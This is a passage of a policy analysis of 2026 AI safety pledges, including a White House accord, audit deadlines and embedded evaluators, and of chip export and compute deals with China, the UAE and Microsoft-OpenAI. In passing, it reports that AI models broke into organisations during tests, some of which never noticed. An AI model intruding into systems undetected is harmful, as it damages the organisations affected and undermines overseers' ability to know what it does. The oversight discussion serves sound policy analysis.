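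The regular meetings could fix this by producing a shared standard, but they may raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Companies that fear such suits may find it safer to agree on paperwork than on limits, even though a joint limit would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

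### How firmly the companies committed themselves

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the Accord is criticized by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, that committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The Accord's signatories state only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers of control. He says a government lawyer would strike out that wording because nobody can prove it false. By his reading, the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet.

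He is right about the main clause but overlooks the end of the text, where the signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. That is a promise, though a vague one that would still fail his tests of verification and enforcement.

The clauses reproduced in press and legal accounts contain no expiry date, review trigger, penalty or exit rule. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* confirms the lack of penalties and adds that companies do not have to publish their audit results. This matters because some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during tests never noticed. An auditor might learn of such a break-in and tell only the company's board.

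Because the Accord has no expiry date, no company can demand looser terms in return for renewing it. In that respect it is more durable than a pledge that ends after two years. But it also has no exit rule, so a company can do less each year without announcing that it has left. It has no review trigger either, so the companies would not have to reconsider the four layers after the next serious incident, though they could discuss it at one of their meetings.

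Other laws may provide some of the missing enforcement. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit could face legal action for misleading its customers or investors. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois already requires safety audits, that California has passed laws to validate AI auditors, and that the FRONTIER Act before Congress contains many of the same principles. A company subject to such laws would gain less by abandoning the Accord. The AI Act similarly supports the EU's Code of Practice.

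### The dates set in December

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, among them. According to the White House, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies would have "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

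The companies also promised to publish "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by 31 December. The phrase comes from the White House statement, which *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more fully than Reuters does. The companies therefore have a deadline for saying when the controls will be ready, but no common deadline for completing them.

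The meeting mostly filled in the pledge's terms rather than reopening them. The four layers and the participating companies stayed the same, and no company won an exemption. The meeting also made the pledge easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask for the name of a company's auditor, whereas in November nobody could have shown that a company was late in hiring one.

Of the December terms, the roadmap comes closest to changing what the companies said in September. They said then that they were committed to robust controls and gave no date, which a strict reader could take to mean at once. If a company's roadmap puts those controls in 2028, it will have an excuse to wait until then. The weaker wording on the board review could have a similar effect, since a company that aimed to hold a meeting and failed would not have broken its word.

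The dates are also in an odd order. A company can hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards, and a board committee that meets in early January may have no standards to judge compliance against. An auditor hired early could help draft better standards, but would then be checking its own work.

The task force's deadline may matter more than the companies'. According to Crowell & Moring, it must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Counted from its creation on 4 October, that falls on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' January deadline. By then a new Congress will have been sitting for about a month, with Democrats controlling both chambers. Companies that want to avoid binding rules have a strong reason to show some progress before then.

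The officials and companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries related to cryptography, the methods that keep data secret. They repeated the government's view that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The reported milestones include nothing specific about cryptography, so this new concern had at least not led anyone to renegotiate the Accord.

### Evaluators inside the companies

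Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more demanding promise on 12 September, in an essay calling for slower development of new models until safeguards could catch up. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and committed OpenAI to do the same. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", which supported the argument but did not commit xAI to anything. Amodei wanted the government to require such evaluators at every frontier developer in the United States, along with transparency and third-party audits.

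An embedded evaluator could see problems that an annual auditor would miss. An outsider with access to OpenAI's alerts might have objected in June, when staff let the test continue. METR's investigators arrived only after the attack. But permanent evaluators may come to depend on the company they work in. Their value will depend on who pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they need its permission to warn a regulator or the public.

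Seventeen days after the essay, Amodei signed an Accord that, as the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus noted, does not mention slowing down. The Accord refers to an external "auditor or evaluator" but does not require the evaluator to be embedded. The December milestones, as Reuters and Sputnik report them, do not mention embedded evaluators either. A company could therefore meet the White House's deadline by hiring an accounting firm to visit once a year, without keeping its September promise.

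Neither report of the December meeting describes Anthropic's or OpenAI's progress on the September pledge. The pledge still matters because it is the only one of these promises that would let outsiders see a dangerous training run while it was under way. Names, start dates and published terms of access would show that the companies meant it. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the companies are starting slowly or quietly backing out.

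### Whether incidents tighten pledges and competition loosens them

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited what rivals might do when they loosened their policies in 2024, 2025 and early 2026. After the breaches of summer 2026, OpenAI tightened its monitoring, both companies promised to admit evaluators, and six companies signed the Accord.

The companies weakened their commitments to stop or to hold back a model, which could make them lose their position in the market. They strengthened monitoring, auditing and reporting, which are much less of a burden and help a company defend itself in court. An incident may therefore lead to a lot of new oversight without restoring any of the promises that companies gave up because of competition.

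Several facts count against the explanation that companies give way whenever competition is strong. Competition can also tighten a pledge, as when Altman matched Amodei's commitment the same day. Anthropic gave reasons for version 3.0 besides its rivals, including the weak science of risk thresholds. And OpenAI accepted a real commercial cost when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals were still releasing models.

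The threat of regulation may also explain the companies' pledges better than the incidents do. By the time the companies signed the Accord, state laws were spreading, Congress had several bills before it, and members of both parties were investigating OpenAI. On the day of the signing, a legal charity in California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. If the companies were mainly responding to lawmakers and courts, their pledges should weaken once that pressure eases, even if incidents continue, but they should last longer if the incidents changed the companies' minds.

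The cases are too few and too close together to separate these causes. Better evidence would come from a year with no public incident and no bill close to passing, in which a rival released a stronger model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI then did not use its clause about rivals, or Anthropic delayed a model despite having only a small lead, the argument that competition loosens pledges would be much weaker.

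## Chip export and compute supply deals under pressure

In a compute deal, each side gives up something valuable, whereas a company that fails to keep a safety pledge rarely owes anyone money. The supplier provides chips, or access to them through a cloud service. The customer pays, and may also invest in the supplier's country or promise to keep the chips away from a third party. Data centres take years to build and fill, so one side usually has to spend first and trust the other to deliver later.

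### The hold-up problem

Economists call this danger the hold-up problem. Once one party has spent money on something that is worth much less outside the deal, the other can demand better terms, because the first would lose money by walking away.

Suppose a Gulf investment fund considers building a data centre for $10 billion, and a supplier promises to sell it chips at an agreed price when the building is ready. The site would earn the fund $16 billion after paying for the chips, a profit of $6 billion, but would sell for only $3 billion without them. Once the building is finished, getting the chips at the agreed price is worth $13 billion to the fund. If the supplier then demands half of that, $6.5 billion, on top of the agreed price, the fund does better to pay, because it keeps $9.5 billion instead of $3 billion. But it still loses $0.5 billion on the project. A fund that foresees this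 won't build, and the supplier will lose the sale.

A second supplier would change the result. If the fund could earn $9 billion with another company's chips, the first supplier's chips would be worth only $7 billion more to it. If the fund paid half of that, it would still make a profit of $2.5 billion.

Building in stages also protects the buyer. With four equal phases, the supplier could demand only about $1.6 billion at a time, and doing so would risk its sales in the remaining phases. The protection is weakest in the last phase, when the supplier has no later sales to lose.

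In an international chip agreement, the government that licenses the exports can also hold up the fund, even if the supplier wants to honor the deal.

### From the H20 to the H200

As a seller, Nvidia faced the same problem. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the company's best AI chips to China, and Nvidia began designing less powerful ones for that market. One of these, the H20, had few customers elsewhere. When the Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration allowed sales again in July in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. Nobody has shown that officials blocked the chip to get the money, but Nvidia was in a poor position to refuse because it held chips made for one country.

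On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to "approved customers" in China. The government would take 25 per cent of sales, and the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off limits. The Commerce Department approved the sales in January 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect its share as a tariff. In eight months the administration had blocked one chip, allowed it again for a fee, and then allowed a more powerful one for a higher fee.

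Few H200s reached China. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, or about 2 per cent of its revenue. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of orders and attributed it to China's efforts to develop competing chips, according to Mint.

The Chinese government was also keeping H200s out. Outlook India's *Nvidia Stops H200 Chip Shipments to China After Jensen Huang's Exit* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting approval to enter the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chinese companies may therefore have wanted more H200s than their government would allow.

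The hold-up problem gives Beijing a good reason for this policy. A company that builds its data centres around American chips has to accept whatever Washington asks for next, while one that can switch to a domestic chip has some bargaining power. Some Chinese companies could also rent better chips than the H200 in Southeast Asian data centres. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

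On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. US permission for the sales remained in place, and Bessent said three days later that he expected no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports. By then the permission had little effect, because Nvidia had stopped shipping and the Chinese government was blocking most imports.

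### The allegations about Nvidia's chief executive

Kress was in charge because Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had lobbied hard for sales to China, had resigned on 12 November. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), the New York Times reported on 29 October that American officials knew of Huang's connection to a Chinese executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry denied it.

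In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. In July the company said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. In August Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips in China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

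Huang has admitted an affair, but the more serious claims remain allegations. The claim that the Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence comes from press accounts of what American officials concluded. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department was investigating possible violations of export law and had reached no conclusion about who she was. The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed over possible smuggling. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate, media reports about its supply chain lack verifiable evidence, and the executive left in August 2025. Observer found no accusation that Huang or Nvidia had made illegal sales.

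Huang was away for 11 days. On 17 November the chair of Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that Trump publicly called for Huang's return on 22 November and that the board voted unanimously for it the next day. Trump, citing the attorney general, said that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. That counts in Huang's favour, but it carries less weight than a published finding. Trump also said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls.

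### What the November rule changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. On 16 November it filed an interim rule on remote access, which means using chips in somebody else's data centre without owning them. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or across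 linked ones. Suppliers now also need licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at half their theoretical speed, 750 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft would allow, in about 16 days and match DeepSeek-V3's training run in less than two months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute to train a substantial model without triggering the rule, but far too little to compete at the frontier.

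The rule is hardest on data-centre operators that have already invested. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, and companies in Southeast Asia built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Operators that already provide more than the threshold now have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports. Chips installed years ago can also need a new authorisation if their owner starts using them to serve such customers.

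BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, since the 2023 text did not expressly cover rented computing power. If the claim stands, operators could be liable for business they had good reason to think was legal. The government may have sound security reasons for the new limit, but the operators, like the Gulf fund, have buildings they can't move and a partner that has changed its terms.

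### Whether the affair caused the rule

BIS filed the rule four days after Huang resigned, which suggests a connection. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Officials were also quarrelling over Megaspeed. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to the company, a step the Treasury and the State Department had wanted for months. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

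Rented chips had been a known gap in the export controls for years before the scandal, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close it. The National Law Review calls BIS's rule "long-awaited", while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of its changes as expected and others as unexpected. The rule runs to 132 pages, which officials are unlikely to have written in four days. BIS's announcement gives the spread of cloud computing as the reason for the rule and mentions neither Huang nor Nvidia.

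The scandal probably hastened a policy that some officials already wanted, and it may have helped the Treasury overcome the Commerce Department's reluctance. Birkland found the same pattern after disasters. The public record doesn't prove either effect. Officials reportedly had intelligence about the Megaspeed executive by spring 2026, so concern about her could have shaped the rule long before newspapers reported it. Dated drafts of the rule would show whether that happened.

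### The trade truce as a dated bargain

In October 2025 Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend for a year many of the trade restrictions their governments had imposed on each other. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. Bessent announced on 23 September that the two sides would extend it to 10 January 2027, to see whether they could negotiate "a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Each government then had to prolong its own suspensions. The main ones are these:

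| Suspended measure | Government that suspended it | Current end date |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of export blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones (the Affiliates Rule) | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls of October 2025 on rare earths, lithium batteries and industrial diamonds | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | January 2027 |
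| Ban on exporting goods with military uses to 16 American companies and organisations | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods | China | 10 January 2027 |

The United States and China directly traded concessions on the Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. China refines 91 per cent of the world's supply, and its new controls had raised fears of a global shortage.

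Nobody has repealed the suspended measures. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the Affiliates Rule will return after 10 January unless BIS acts. A return to the suspended measures would hurt both countries, so both have a reason to renew the suspensions, and neither can get what it wants by letting the date pass.

The extension went through even though the parties were unhappy with each other. American officials said China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, and Trade Representative Greer demanded "concrete actions" on rare earths. The US Supreme Court had also changed the bargain by striking down Trump's emergency tariffs earlier in 2026, and he now plans to replace them under another law. The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* reports that China warned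 it might adjust its own measures in response.

The November chip rule was a harder test because BIS issued it a week after both governments formalised the extension. China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures". The published suspensions don't cover rented computing power, so China would struggle to show that the United States had broken a specific term. But a truce that freezes old restrictions is much less valuable to China if the United States can impose new ones.

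China had an early opportunity to retaliate when its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which was on a separate schedule, was due to end on 27 November. China extended the suspension on 24 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Restoring the ban would have hurt American makers of semiconductors and military equipment, but it would also have risked what China was getting from the truce.

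The truce may have restrained the United States more than its written terms required. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump, asked about the delay in restricting Megaspeed, suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is right, the truce gave officials a reason to go easy on suspected smuggling, which may have made the eventual response more abrupt. The Head Topics column *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* says the administration has since blacklisted the company.

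The truce therefore lasts until 10 January. Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The latest extensions aligned the expiry of the minerals suspension with that of the other measures. This makes it easier to trade one measure for another, but it also means that almost all of them could lapse at about the same time.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. G42, an Emirati company with close links to the state, would build it, and American companies would run much of the computing. The press reported that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those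 in the Emirates and to prevent anyone from diverting the chips to China.

Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had already removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to satisfy the US government. Those steps were hard to reverse and gave G42 no legal right to any chips.

The Commerce Department issued the first licences under the US chip deal with the United Arab Emirates only in October 2025, after the Emirates had made plans for matching investments. Those licences left out G42, an Emirati AI company. In November the department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year given in press reports.

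The deal is open to renegotiation mainly because of the licence. The Emirates have to build and power the site before it can use the chips, while American officials decide on each batch separately and can add conditions. The November 2026 rule added a condition for everyone, a limit on serving Chinese companies, which also applies to data centres in Abu Dhabi.

Other features limit how much the United States can demand. American companies are due to operate most of the chips, so refusing export licences would hurt them too. The Emirates can also hold back their investments in the United States if the licences stop. Matching chip deliveries to investments in stages protects both sides better than a single large payment would, though the Emirates remain more exposed because their campus is useless for AI without chips. The United States becomes more exposed after delivery because it can't easily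 recover chips already in Abu Dhabi, although it can refuse the next batch.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested first in its deal with OpenAI, putting in $1 billion in 2019 and eventually committing about $13 billion, much of it as computing power. In return it received a share of OpenAI's revenue and rights to its technology. Those rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

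This gave OpenAI leverage to demand better terms from its investor, Microsoft, which had already spent the money. A declaration by OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from the most valuable products. The definition of AGI was so vague that the board could arguably make this declaration long before everyone agreed that AGI existed. The clause's basic fault as a review trigger was that OpenAI both decided whether AGI had been reached and stood to gain from saying it had.

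Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI. By 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its business into a more conventional company, and some of the investment it had been promised depended on the conversion. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to convert, so each company could block something the other badly wanted.

Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after verification. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent in the new company, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft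 gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

The expert panel took the decision away from the interested party, but AGI was still just as hard to define, and billions of dollars in revenue payments still depended on the decision. Either company could have disputed the choice of experts or the evidence they used.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their deal again. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products until 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through other cloud providers. Because the payments no longer depend on a milestone that nobody could measure well, OpenAI no longer has a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft no longer has one to resist a declaration.

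Microsoft and OpenAI kept their agreement through two revisions in six months, and each gave something up both times. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI probably helped, because Microsoft loses money if it damages OpenAI. Either company can also sue the other over a broken term, while the Emirates have no such protection as they wait for an export licence. The companies kept renegotiating because the deal was exclusive. OpenAI's need for computing power and customers grew faster than one supplier could comfortably serve, so the contract gave it a reason to ask for new terms each time it outgrew the old ones.
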